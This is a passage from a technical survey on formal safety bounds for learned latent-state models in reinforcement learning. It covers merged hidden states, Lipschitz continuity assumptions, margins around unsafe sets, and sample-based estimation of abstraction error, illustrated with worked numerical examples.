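The latent model is exact and the latent score is the same in every row, yet the system becomes unsafe when a is below 0.5. The defect gives the lowest true score exactly. The width formula is much looser, and at a = 0.8 it cannot confirm that the system is safe.

### Keeping the missing information

One remedy is to split abstract states until the states in each group behave alike. For a learned encoder, this means training it to keep the information that safety depends on. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of encoders to compress the four cartpole variables into two numbers, and gave one encoder in each pair an extra loss that penalised it for losing the cart's position. The extra loss reduced the error in the recovered position from 14 centimetres to 0.6. It also reduced the median estimate of how much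 the safety score varies among states merged into one abstract state from 0.80 to 0.03. The score is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its edge.

After the margins for model error and fiber defect were subtracted, the estimated bound still classed some region as safe for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss, but for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. This difference could not have been predicted from model error alone, which was slightly higher on average with the extra loss. The two groups differed more in their bounds than in actual safety, since 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track. The margins are estimates from samples, and at the slowest setting of one design parameter, the number of encoders with a region classed as safe falls from 29 to 3.

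Splitting abstract states also requires more data. In the sample bound of Starre and colleagues, the number of samples needed for each abstract state and action grows roughly in proportion to the number of abstract states. Doubling the number of abstract states therefore roughly quadruples the total number of samples needed.

If a sensor is too expensive to deploy, engineers can still use it in training. Kim and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the model's codes contained no more information about the current safety label than before, and the filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with an infrared camera. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not infer how hot the wax was.

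### Using the history

If the difference between merged states affects what the agent observes, a record of past observations can substitute for the missing measurement. In *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (2025), Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues build models whose states are short sequences of recent abstract states. In a two-dimensional test system, they compared a model with 729 cells and no memory to one with 81 cells and a memory of two steps. Both models have 531,441 transition probabilities, but the one with memory predicted the distribution of the real state more accurately. Banse and colleagues also prove bounds on the total variation error, but acknowledge that these often exceed 1. The bounds apply to the state at a single time, so they do not directly limit the probability that a violation occurs at some point during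 a run.

A fixed number of past steps may be too few. A belief instead summarises the whole history as a probability distribution over the possible real states. For the robot on the ramp, the belief is the probability that the brakes are worn, which falls from 0.5 to 0.10 over ten safe steps. A model that tracks this probability exactly predicts the fleet's ten-step failure probability of 0.45. The prediction is still an average over robots, and the model must start with the correct share of worn brakes.

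Updating a belief correctly requires a model of the environment. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024) learn this model by training a WAE-MDP with access to the real state, which a simulator or extra laboratory sensors can provide. A second network learns to compute the next belief from the current belief, the action and the new observation. After training, the agent needs only its observations.

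Avalos and colleagues prove that the gap between real and latent returns, averaged over the histories the policy produces, is at most L / (1 − γ), where L combines the errors in rewards, transitions, observations and belief updates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a transition error above roughly 0.01 makes this bound uninformative, as it did for fully observed systems.

In one experiment, Avalos and colleagues compared three methods on a task where agents had to name the suit of a card they had seen eight steps earlier, and only the new method succeeded. They measured returns, not safety violations, and left formally verifiable policies to future work. Using history also cannot help in the impossibility example, because the hidden coordinate never affects the observations.

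### Assuming the worst hidden state

The remaining option is to assume that an adversary controls the hidden difference. The model would then use a failure probability of 0.2 for every robot on the ramp. This gives a ten-step risk of 0.89, which is correct for robots with worn brakes but about twice the fleet's average. A shield with a threshold of 0.02 would keep all robots off the ramp. If the adversary can choose a different hidden state at each step, it may also combine behaviours in ways that no real robot does, which makes the result even more conservative.

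*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to latent codes by treating a code as safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it. Safe states that share a code with an unsafe one are therefore treated as unsafe. In the impossibility example, every code has at least one unsafe real state that maps to it, so no code counts as safe. Applying the rule to a neural encoder also requires searching all the real states that map to each code, and missing an unsafe one invalidates the guarantee.

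A statistical version of this caution worked in the rice experiment, but it also stopped many harmless motions. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set the predicted risk at which the robot had to stop, aiming to let through about 12 percent of the motions that would cause a spill. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch, but 0.02 for the colour-only model because it often underestimated the danger. With these thresholds, the robot spilled rice in 14 percent of full-bottle trials with either model. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the robot completed the motion in 60 percent of trials with touch and 18 percent without it.

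## What the bounds assume about Lipschitz continuity

A total variation error is already a difference between probabilities, so the coupling bounds could simply add it up over the steps of a run. A Wasserstein error is a distance, such as a number of metres, and turning it into a difference in value or risk takes a conversion factor. That factor is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch distances. If f has the constant K, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K d(x, y) for all x and y. Drawing x and y from the best coupling of two distributions μ and ν and averaging both sides gives

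|average of f under μ − average of f under ν| ≤ K × W(μ, ν).

Suppose a cost changes by at most 3 per metre and a model misplaces a robot by 1 centimetre on average. The predicted cost is then wrong by at most 0.03 on average. If the cost can change arbitrarily steeply, the same position error gives no such bound on the error in the predicted cost.

### The constant of the value function

In the error terms of Gelada and colleagues, f is the latent model's value function. Its Lipschitz constant depends on K_R and K_P, the constants of the model's reward and transition functions. For two latent states at distance d, the rewards differ by at most K_R d, and the next-state distributions are at most K_P d apart in Wasserstein distance.

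To derive the value function's constant, start from a value of 0 everywhere and repeatedly add the reward to γ times the expected next value. Let K_i be the constant after i rounds. Between two states at distance d, the reward differs by at most K_R d, and the expected next value by at most K_i K_P d. Therefore

K_{i+1} ≤ K_R + γ K_P K_i.

*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) uses the same recursion. After n rounds, it gives K_R(1 + γK_P + … + (γK_P)ⁿ⁻¹), which converges to K_R / (1 − γK_P) if γK_P is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

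| K_P | γK_P at γ = 0.99 | Constant after 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 9.2 K_R | 9.2 K_R |
| 1 | 0.99 | 63 K_R | 100 K_R |
| 1.01 | 0.9999 | 99.5 K_R | 10,000 K_R |
| 1.05 | 1.0395 | 1,193 K_R | none |

At γ = 0.99, the condition fails once K_P reaches 1.0101. Gelada and colleagues assume that it holds and call this assumption "relatively strong", but add that it is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time. The constant is then finite, but for K_P = 1.05 it is about 6.5 billion times K_R after 500 steps.

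K_P also depends on the policy. Suppose the next state changes by at most K_s per unit of change in the state and K_a per unit of change in the action, and the policy's action changes by at most K_π per unit of change in the state. Then K_P is at most K_s + K_π K_a, so the condition holds if γ times this sum is below 1. The sum can overestimate K_P. For example, if a controller pushes a robot back by 20 percent of its deviation at every step, the loop multiplies distances by 0.8, but the formula adds the correction instead of subtracting it and gives 1.2.

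A shield alone can violate the Lipschitz condition. The water-tank shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, so two almost equal water levels can lead to opposite actions, and K_π is infinite. Gelada and colleagues prove that an optimal policy's value function has the Lipschitz constant K_R / (1 − γK_P) even if the policy switches actions abruptly, because the maximum of several Lipschitz functions is no steeper than the steepest of them. Their argument requires every state to have the same available actions, but a shield removes actions in some states.

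Some bounds use the Lipschitz constant of the real system instead of the model's. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) bounds a policy's real discounted cost by its average cost over several simulators plus γL_C / (1 − γ) times the average Wasserstein gap between simulated and real transitions. L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the expected cost in the real system, which nobody knows before deployment. *SPiDR* therefore replaces the whole term with a weight λ times the disagreement between the simulators. The guarantee holds if λ is large enough, but in practice engineers have to tune it. Policies trained this way kept within their cost limits on two real robots, which supports the method but does not verify L_C.

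### When the dynamics stretch distances

A large K_P can reflect a real problem, because it also determines how quickly predictions drift. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the Wasserstein error after n steps. If the one-step error is at most Δ everywhere, each step adds a new error of Δ and stretches the old one by a factor of K, so the total is at most

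Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the bound after 100 steps is 1 centimetre for K = 0.9, 10 centimetres for K = 1 and 2.6 metres for K = 1.05. The bound is tight for deterministic linear systems.

K can be the smaller of the model's and the real system's Lipschitz constants. Forcing the model to be smooth can therefore lower K, but it can also increase the model's error. If the real system moves two states from a distance d to a distance 1.05d and the model keeps them at most d apart, the triangle inequality implies a model error of at least 0.025d for one of them. For states 10 metres apart, that is 25 centimetres. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes from the bound of Asadi and colleagues that choosing the model's constant involves a trade-off.

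Even simple environments can double the distance between two states. In a gridworld that Asadi and colleagues describe, two neighbouring robots both try to move up, but a wall blocks one of them. Their distance, counted in horizontal and vertical moves, grows from 1 to 2. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the value bound requires a discount factor below ½.

When γK_P exceeds 1, a weaker form of continuity may remain. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) proves that, for systems in a bounded space with a Lipschitz reward, the values of two states a distance d apart differ by at most a constant times d^β, where β = ln(1/γ) / ln K_P. For K_P = 1.05 and γ = 0.99, β is about 0.21, so the states must be about 70,000 times closer to make this bound ten times smaller. The value function itself can also lose smoothness. For the map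 x → 4x(1 − x) with reward x and any γ of at least ½, it has no derivative at any point.

K_P describes the worst single step, which may be rare. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) gives a weaker condition for deterministic dynamics, based on the long-run average rate at which nearby runs separate. If this rate, the Lyapunov exponent, is below −ln γ, the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state. Some steps may then stretch distances by more than 1/γ if others shrink them enough.

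### A violation is a jump

Smooth dynamics are not enough for safety, as the earlier example of the robot near the end of its track showed. In an extreme case, every position of 1 or more is unsafe, the model places the agent at 0.999, and the real system places it at 1.001. The Wasserstein distance between the two is only 0.002, but the violation probability is 0 in the model and 1 in the real system.

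A violation probability is the expected value of the indicator of the unsafe set, which is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Because the indicator jumps at the boundary, its Lipschitz constant is infinite. Using it as the reward makes K_R infinite, so the value bound is vacuous even if γK_P is well below 1. The lemma of As and colleagues has the same problem when the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, since L_C may then be infinite.

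### Putting the label into the distance

One repair is to change the distance so that no safe state is close to an unsafe one. In the latent models of Delgrange and colleagues, some bits of the code record the labels, so a safe code and an unsafe code are always at least 1 apart. The indicator's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1. In the example, the model's prediction and the real outcome differ in the "unsafe" bit, so the abstraction error is at least 1 instead of 0.002, and the disagreement shows up in the loss.

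If the rest of the code is continuous, however, the jump can reappear in K_P. Suppose the agent moves forward by 0.05 per step. It moves from 0.9495 to 0.9995 and from 0.9505 to 1.0005, which are on opposite sides of the boundary. The distance grows from 0.001 to at least 1, so K_P is at least 1,000. Label bits are therefore enough for finite latent spaces but not for continuous ones.

### A margin around the unsafe set

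Another repair keeps the ordinary distance and enlarges the unsafe set in the model by a margin δ. Let X be the real next state and Y the predicted one, drawn from the best coupling. If X is unsafe, then either Y is within δ of the unsafe set, or X and Y are more than δ apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches δ is at most its average divided by δ. The average distance between X and Y is W, so

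true probability of unsafe ≤ model probability of being within δ of unsafe + W/δ.

With W = 0.002 and δ = 0.1, if the model keeps the agent below 0.9, the real risk is at most 0.02. No smaller extra term is valid in general. If the model places the agent just below 0.9, the real system could place 2 percent of the probability at the boundary and the rest where the model predicts, and the Wasserstein distance between the two would be about 0.002. For unsafe sets of suitable shape, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) computes the worst probability over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance, which can give a smaller bound than a single fixed margin.

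Widening the margin δ reduces W/δ but classes more safe behaviour as dangerous. If random noise gives the model's next position a probability density of at most M per metre, a margin at a single boundary adds at most Mδ to the model's risk. The total error is smallest at δ = √(W/M), where it equals 2√(MW). For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, M is about 4. A Wasserstein error of just 0.1 millimetres then gives an error term of 0.04 for a single step, and halving that term requires cutting the Wasserstein error to a quarter.

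The argument extends to whole runs. If we couple the model and the real system step by step, their expected distance grows as in the bound of Asadi and colleagues. Doob's maximal inequality, an extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences, then limits the probability that the distance ever reaches δ within k steps. For a fixed policy, a common starting state and a loop constant K of at least 1,

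true violation probability ≤ model probability of coming within δ of unsafe + (Δ/δ)(1 + K + … + Kᵏ⁻¹).

Over 100 steps with a margin of 10 centimetres, an error term of 0.01 requires a one-step error of at most 0.01 millimetres if K = 1, and about 0.0004 millimetres if K = 1.05. A one-step error of 1 millimetre makes the bound vacuous even for K = 1.

The extra term disappears if Δ limits the maximum distance that any part of the probability mass moves, not just the average. With K = 1, errors of at most 1 millimetre per step add up to at most 10 centimetres after 100 steps, so a margin slightly wider than that covers them completely. Haesaert and Soudjani's delivery robot is an example, since it always stayed within 0.6 units of its modelled position.

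*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) gives a bound without the extra term for a safety filter that simulates possible runs. A run fails if its safety score falls to 0, but the filter counts it as a failure if the score falls to L_H β, where L_H is the score's Lipschitz constant with respect to the disturbances and β is the radius of the set of possible disturbance distributions. With this margin, the filter needs samples only from its nominal distribution. When no analytical bound on L_H is available, the method estimates L_H from data, which weakens the guarantee because the estimate may be too low.

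### Smoothed costs

One can replace the sharp-edged margin with a cost that is 1 in the unsafe set and falls linearly to 0 at a distance of δ. This cost has a Lipschitz constant of 1/δ and is never below the indicator of the unsafe set, so the real risk is at most the model's average cost plus W/δ. This bound is at least as tight as the sharp-edged one, because an agent halfway into the margin adds ½ instead of 1.

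The ramp is a simple barrier function. Any nonnegative function that is at least 1 on the unsafe set would also work, and its steepest slope would replace 1/δ. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) replaces the indicator with such functions and applies Markov's inequality to them.

Robot planners can also work directly with the distance to an obstacle. *DR2-MPPI* (2026) defines a loss from the robot's clearance that changes by at most 1 metre when an obstacle moves by 1 metre. It then limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share 1 − α of outcomes. If the real distribution is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the sampled one, this average rises by at most ε / (1 − α). For α = 0.95 and ε = 1 centimetre, the robot has to keep an extra 20 centimetres of clearance. Markov's inequality gives the same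 ratio, since an error that averages 1 centimetre reaches 20 centimetres with a probability of at most 5 percent.

### Why finite latent spaces avoid the constants

In the discrete metric, where any two distinct states are at distance 1, every function with values between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, including the indicator of an unsafe set. The Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance, which can't exceed 1, so K_P is at most 1 and γK_P < 1 always holds.

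For rewards, Delgrange and colleagues still use the Lipschitz constants K_R and K_P, which can be computed from a finite latent MDP in polynomial time. Their bound uses the smaller of K_R / (1 − γK_P) and the highest latent reward divided by 1 − γ. Their bound for safety labels, γL / (1 − γ), contains neither constant.

The drawback of the discrete metric is that every wrong prediction counts fully, however small the error. Asadi and colleagues give an example in which the real system moves a state up or down by c₁ at random, while the model moves it by c₂. From a given starting point, the total variation distance is 1 unless the two numbers are equal, but the Wasserstein distance is only |c₁ − c₂|. A finite model has the same problem at the edges of its abstract states. If the robot ends up 1 millimetre across an edge, the error is as large under the discrete metric as if the model had predicted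 the wrong building. Some of the large transition losses of WAE-MDPs may come from harmless mismatches of this kind.

A compromise metric that keeps differently labelled states 1 apart and places similar states with equal labels closer together can still have a large K_P. For example, if two states at distance 0.01 have probabilities of falling at the next step that differ by 0.02, K_P is at least 2. To keep K_P small, the distance has to reflect future behaviour as well as current labels, as the bisimulation metric does. It satisfies γ W_d(P(· | s), P(· | t)) ≤ d(s, t), so γK_P is at most 1, and the discounted violation probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Unlike the discrete metric, the bisimulation metric depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

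### Controlling the constant of a neural network

For a continuous latent model, engineers need an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. If the network computes the next state from the current state and random noise, K_P is at most the network's largest Lipschitz constant with respect to the state, taken over all fixed values of the noise.

A gradient penalty is the simplest way to influence the Lipschitz constant. A differentiable function has a constant of at most 1 exactly when its gradient has a length of at most 1 everywhere. During training, Delgrange and colleagues pick random points on the straight lines between pairs of samples and penalise their critic networks if the gradient's length at those points differs from 1. This encourages the right slope at the chosen points but does not prove that the constant is at most 1, because the gradient may be longer elsewhere.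 A critic that is too steep can overestimate the Wasserstein distance.

Spectral norms give a guaranteed upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with 0, never increases distances, so the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Ten layers with a norm of 1.2 give a bound of 6.2. Dividing each matrix by its norm lowers the bound to 1. The product can be far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction the most. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite, the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every distance unchanged.

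Finding the exact constant is much harder. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that it is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 22/21, even for deep networks with a single input. Such a network can fold the interval from 0 to 1 exponentially many times, creating exponentially many pieces where the slope might be steepest.

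These results concern worst-case networks, but a guarantee needs only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that is practical to compute and below 1/γ. Building the model from layers with a norm of at most 1 ensures such a bound. However, the smoother model may be a poor fit for a system that moves nearby states apart, and the poor fit adds to the abstraction error.

### Contacts and switches

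Some real systems are not Lipschitz. A ball that just clears the edge of a step flies on, while one a millimetre lower bounces back. Thermostats, gearboxes and walking robots have similar thresholds. Two states on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close and still have next states far apart, so the true Lipschitz constant K_P is infinite.

Noise makes the constant finite but not necessarily small. Suppose the two outcomes are 50 centimetres apart and the ball's height varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The probability of hitting the step can then change by up to 40 per metre of height, which gives a K_P of about 20. Harder and Peitz prove that Gaussian noise at every step makes the value function differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable. Their formula for the slope divides by the variance of the noise, so it gives no single bound on the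 slope that holds as the noise shrinks.

A bound that uses only the latent model's Lipschitz constant can still be valid for a system that jumps at a threshold, since a neural network may be smooth where the real system is not. But a continuous model cannot reproduce the jump. If the outcomes on the two sides are 50 centimetres apart, the model's error near the threshold is at least about 25 centimetres on one side. The global loss must include this error, but a local loss may barely reflect it if the policy rarely comes close to the threshold.

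Lipschitz dynamics are sufficient for a Lipschitz value function but not necessary. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a system on the interval from 0 to 1 in which the agent picks a number a. The system jumps to 1 from any state below a, jumps to 0 from any state above a, and stays where it is if the state equals a. These transitions are discontinuous, yet the highest probability of reaching 1 is 1 from every state, because the agent can always choose a = 1. Under the fixed policy a = ½, the probability drops from 1 to 0 at ½. The best or worst value over all policies can therefore be Lipschitz even when the value of a single policy is not.

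### Grids and smooth transition densities

Formal verification has long used a different Lipschitz assumption, which avoids the problem with indicators. *FAUST2* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes a software tool that divides a bounded continuous state space into cells and picks one representative point in each. In the finite model, the probability of moving from one cell to another is the true probability of moving from the first cell's representative point into the second cell. The user has to supply the true dynamics, so the only error comes from treating all points in a cell alike.

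The tool assumes that the next state has a probability density t(s̄ | s), and that this density changes by at most h per unit of distance when the current state s changes. For two points in a cell of diameter δ, the probabilities of moving into any set A differ by at most hδ times the volume of A. The one-step error for any event is therefore at most

E = h × δ × volume of the state space,

and the error over N steps is at most NE. This bound applies directly to probabilities of events, so a sharp boundary around the unsafe set does no harm. In exchange, the dynamics must be random enough to have a smooth density.

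*Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) computes Lipschitz constants by maximising the derivatives of the density. In an example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the constant h is 1 / (σ²√(2πe)). For σ = 0.1, h is about 24, and keeping the error to at most 0.01 over ten steps on an interval of length 1 requires roughly 24,000 cells. For σ = 0.01, the same error limit requires roughly 2.4 million cells. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

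Much of this effort comes from using the steepest slope everywhere. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues reduce it by computing a separate constant for each pair of cells and subdividing only the cells with large errors. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.1, separate constants reduce the factor of 24 to about 8 when the cells are small. The tool does not cover discontinuous densities or systems in which noise affects only some of the variables. The second restriction excludes many mechanical models, where the current position and velocity exactly determine the next position.

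A margin can also account for the size of a cell. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) tightens the safety constraints by a distance r, chosen so that if a run from the centre of a cell meets the tighter constraints, runs from anywhere in the cell are safe.

When the dynamics are unknown, the Lipschitz constant of the real system has to be assumed. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates transition probabilities from data at finitely many points of each cell. To extend the estimates to the rest of the cell, it assumes a finite Lipschitz constant there. Two nearby sample points with very different behaviour can prove that a proposed constant is too small, but no finite sample can prove that it is large enough, so engineers have to justify it from physical knowledge, such as a known minimum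 noise level or maximum speed.

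## Estimating the abstraction error from samples

All the bounds so far require a value for the abstraction error, which for a learned model has to be estimated from data. The transition loss compares the model's distribution over next abstract states with the real system's. The model's distribution is available directly, but in a continuous environment states hardly ever recur, so a run usually gives only one sample from the real system's distribution for each state visited.

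A single observed transition from a state doesn't show whether the outcome was random. If no state occurs twice in the data, the data fit both a deterministic rule that maps each state to its observed successor and a rule under which every step is random. The same model can have very different transition losses under these two rules, so without further assumptions, even an extremely long log of transitions does not determine the loss.

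### The estimator and its sample count

Delgrange and colleagues note that a direct estimate would require a generative model, a simulator that can start from any chosen state and produce many successors. They estimate an upper bound instead. For each observed transition, they compare the model's prediction with the distribution that puts all its probability on the abstract state that actually came next. The total variation distance between the two is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the observed state. The estimate is the average over a run of T steps:

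L̂ = average over t of [1 − P̄(φ(sₜ₊₁) | φ(sₜ), aₜ)].

The true next-state distribution is an average of single-outcome distributions, one for each possible successor. Its distance from the model's distribution is at most the average distance of the single-outcome distributions from it, so L̂ converges to a value at or above the true local loss.

The required number of steps comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of T independent quantities between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Tε²). Delgrange and colleagues estimate the reward loss from the same run, so either of two estimates can fail. To keep the total probability of failure at or below δ, they require

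T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the accuracy of the estimate. The VAE-MDP experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which takes about 33,400 steps. This ε is too coarse for a safety guarantee, because at γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies the loss by 99, so ε alone adds 0.99 to a bound on a probability. With ε = 0.0005 it adds 0.05, but 95 percent confidence then takes about 8.8 million steps. Reducing that to 0.01 takes about 220 million steps.

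### Randomness counts as error

The estimator has a more basic problem, which more data cannot solve. In the corridor, where the real robot stays, exits or falls with probabilities of 0.9, 0.097 and 0.003, the estimate for a perfect model converges to

1 − (0.9² + 0.097² + 0.003²) ≈ 0.1806.

The flawed model gives the exit a probability of 0.099 and a fall 0.001. Its estimate converges to

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.097 × 0.099 + 0.003 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1804.

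The flawed model gets a slightly better score, although it understates the risk of falling by two thirds. Its real error is 0.002, and almost all of the estimate comes from the randomness of the corridor. At γ = 0.99, the bound would be about 18 even for the perfect model.

A model in which the robot always stays in the corridor would score even better, at 0.1. Its real error is also 0.1, so the estimate is a valid upper bound, but the model assigns probability 0 to a fall. Selecting models by estimated loss can therefore favour overconfident ones that leave out rare accidents.

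The same value can also be the true loss. Suppose the abstract states are cells 10 centimetres long, and a robot advances exactly 1 centimetre per step. The robot crosses into the next cell in one step out of ten, and its exact position determines when. A model that predicts a crossing with probability 0.1 is wrong by 0.1 at nine positions and by 0.9 at the tenth. Its true loss is 0.18, which matches the estimate.

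Delgrange and colleagues expect the true loss to often be lower than the estimate, because the estimate grows when the model's predictions are spread out. Their example is a state that moves deterministically to a nearby state with the same code. But in a deterministic system, the real distribution has only one outcome, so the upper bound equals the true loss. The estimate is too high only where the real next abstract state is random.

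The standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum compute the next state by a fixed formula, so randomness enters mainly when an episode ends and a new one begins. In the WAE-MDP experiments of Delgrange and colleagues, the agent waits about three steps on average in the reset state, so resets account for only a few percent of all steps. Resets can explain a few hundredths of the losses of 0.38 to 0.65 on these four tasks. The rest must be real abstraction error, from merged states or a poor fit. LunarLander's engines are slightly noisy, so randomness may explain a larger share of its loss of 0.131.

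### Bounds from below

A log can also provide a lower bound on the loss. Engineers can pool all visits to the same abstract state and compare the observed frequencies of its successors with the model's probabilities. With enough data, this gives the correct error of 0.002 in the corridor, where all positions behave alike. For the robot that advances 1 centimetre per step, it gives 0 and misses the merging error, because pooling averages over the merged states and the resulting frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 match the model exactly.

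The true loss therefore lies between the pooled error and L̂. This interval is 0.002 to 0.18 in the corridor and 0 to 0.18 for the steadily advancing robot. The true loss is at one end of the interval in the first case and at the opposite end in the second.

The critic networks used to train WAE-MDPs could raise the lower bound. A critic takes the real state as an input, so it can learn differences between states that the embedding merges. If its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the average difference it measures on fresh data cannot systematically exceed the true loss. A good critic would recover the 0.18 for the advancing robot, but no critic could measure more than 0.002 in the corridor. On its own training data, a flexible enough critic could memorise every successor and give about 0.18 in both cases.

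### Successive steps are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but consecutive steps of a run depend on each other. In the appendix, Delgrange and colleagues argue that ergodicity lets them treat each transition as an independent draw from the stationary distribution "in the limit", and they apply the inequality to all T steps. Ergodicity ensures that the average converges, but it doesn't make neighbouring steps independent, and the formula for T doesn't correct for their dependence.

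The size of the correction depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the state to become nearly independent of where the run started. Suppose a robot works in two halls and changes halls with probability 1/1,000 at each step. The terms of L̂ are 0 in one hall and 0.4 in the other, so the true average is 0.2. In 33,400 steps the robot changes halls only about 33 times, so the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.035, compared with 0.001 for independent samples. Matching the accuracy of independent samples takes about 1,000 times as many steps, so 8.8 million independent samples become nearly 9 billion steps.

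A single run may not reveal the problem. If the robot never leaves the first hall, its data look as if they came from a rapidly mixing system with no error.

Episodic tasks avoid the problem of dependent samples, because complete episodes are independent if each begins with a fresh random start. If all episodes last 200 steps, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of the terms within each episode, which lies between 0 and 1. An accuracy of 0.01 then requires 33,400 episodes instead of 33,400 steps, or about 6.7 million steps in total. This is a worst-case count, and fewer episodes would be enough if their averages differ little.

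### Repeated draws from a simulator

If a simulator can return to a chosen state, engineers can draw many successors from that state and compare their frequencies with the model's probabilities. With one draw per state, this is the estimator of Delgrange and colleagues. More draws reduce the share of the result that is due to randomness. The table shows the expected distance in the corridor.

| Draws from the same state | Perfect model | Flawed model, real error 0.002 |
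|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1806 | 0.1804 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0036 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0021 |

The two models become distinguishable only at around 10,000 draws, and this number rises with the number of possible successors. For n successors and m draws, the expected sampling error in total variation is at most ½√((n − 1)/m). With three successors, 5,000 draws lower this bound to 0.01. If all 16,384 latent states of LunarLander were possible successors, the same bound would require about 41 million draws for each real state and action.

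Engineers can remove the effect of randomness by measuring the squared error Σ(P − P̄)² instead, using two draws per state. This error equals ΣP² − 2ΣPP̄ + ΣP̄². They get the last sum from the model, the middle one from L̂, and the first from the share of states in which both draws agree. But the result is noisy. In the corridor the squared error is only 0.000008, and detecting it would take hundreds of millions of pairs of draws.

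In continuous latent spaces, the natural measure of the abstraction error is the Wasserstein distance between the sampled successors and the model's distribution. Richard Dudley showed in 1969 that, in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the sampling error can shrink as slowly as m^(−1/d) with m samples. Samples are sparse in a high-dimensional space, so much of the probability mass has to travel far to reach the nearest one. LunarLander, for example, has eight state variables. If the next state is uniformly distributed over an eight-dimensional unit cube, then even with a million draws and a perfect model, at least half of the mass is more than 0.13 away from every sampled point, so the measured distance is at least 0.06. Reducing the sampling error tenfold takes about 100 million times as many draws.

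The rate improves if the next state can vary in only a few directions. For example, if two sources of noise determine the next state, its possible values form a two-dimensional surface, so the slow eight-dimensional rate no longer applies. A deterministic system needs only one draw because the next state doesn't vary.

All these methods measure the model's error relative to the simulator. Any difference between the simulator and the real system has to be added to that error, and repeated simulation does not measure this difference.

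### Disagreement between simulators

In *SPiDR*, As and colleagues add a penalty to the cost equal to the weight λ times the disagreement v between simulators. To compute v, they give the same state and action to many simulators, each with randomly chosen physical parameters such as mass or motor strength, and draw one next state from each. The disagreement is the sum of the variances of the predicted coordinates across these simulators, so computing it requires no real data.

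As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest Wasserstein gap between a simulator and the real system at a given state and action is at most

C₁v + C₂κ + terms that vanish as the number of simulators grows.

κ is an assumed upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average simulator, both for the real system and for each simulator. On a bounded state space, this assumption already bounds the Wasserstein gap through Pinsker's inequality, and measuring v can only tighten that bound. Engineers without real data cannot verify κ. The proof also assumes that the sampled next states always have some minimum spread. This is necessary because v is a squared distance, so a spread ten times smaller makes v a hundred times smaller.

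If all simulators make the same mistake, their disagreement does not reveal it. Suppose simulators with different friction values predict that a braking robot will stop after 2.0 to 2.2 metres, but none of them includes a wet floor, where it needs 3 metres. The predictions differ by at most 0.2 metres, but on the wet floor they are all wrong by at least 0.8 metres.

The disagreement v can also overestimate the gap between the simulators and the real system, because it includes ordinary randomness. In an example by As and colleagues, all simulators are identical and move the agent to one of two states with roughly equal probability. The real probabilities differ from the simulated ones by an amount that can be arbitrarily close to 0. Because the two states are 1 apart, v is close to 0.25 however small that difference is.

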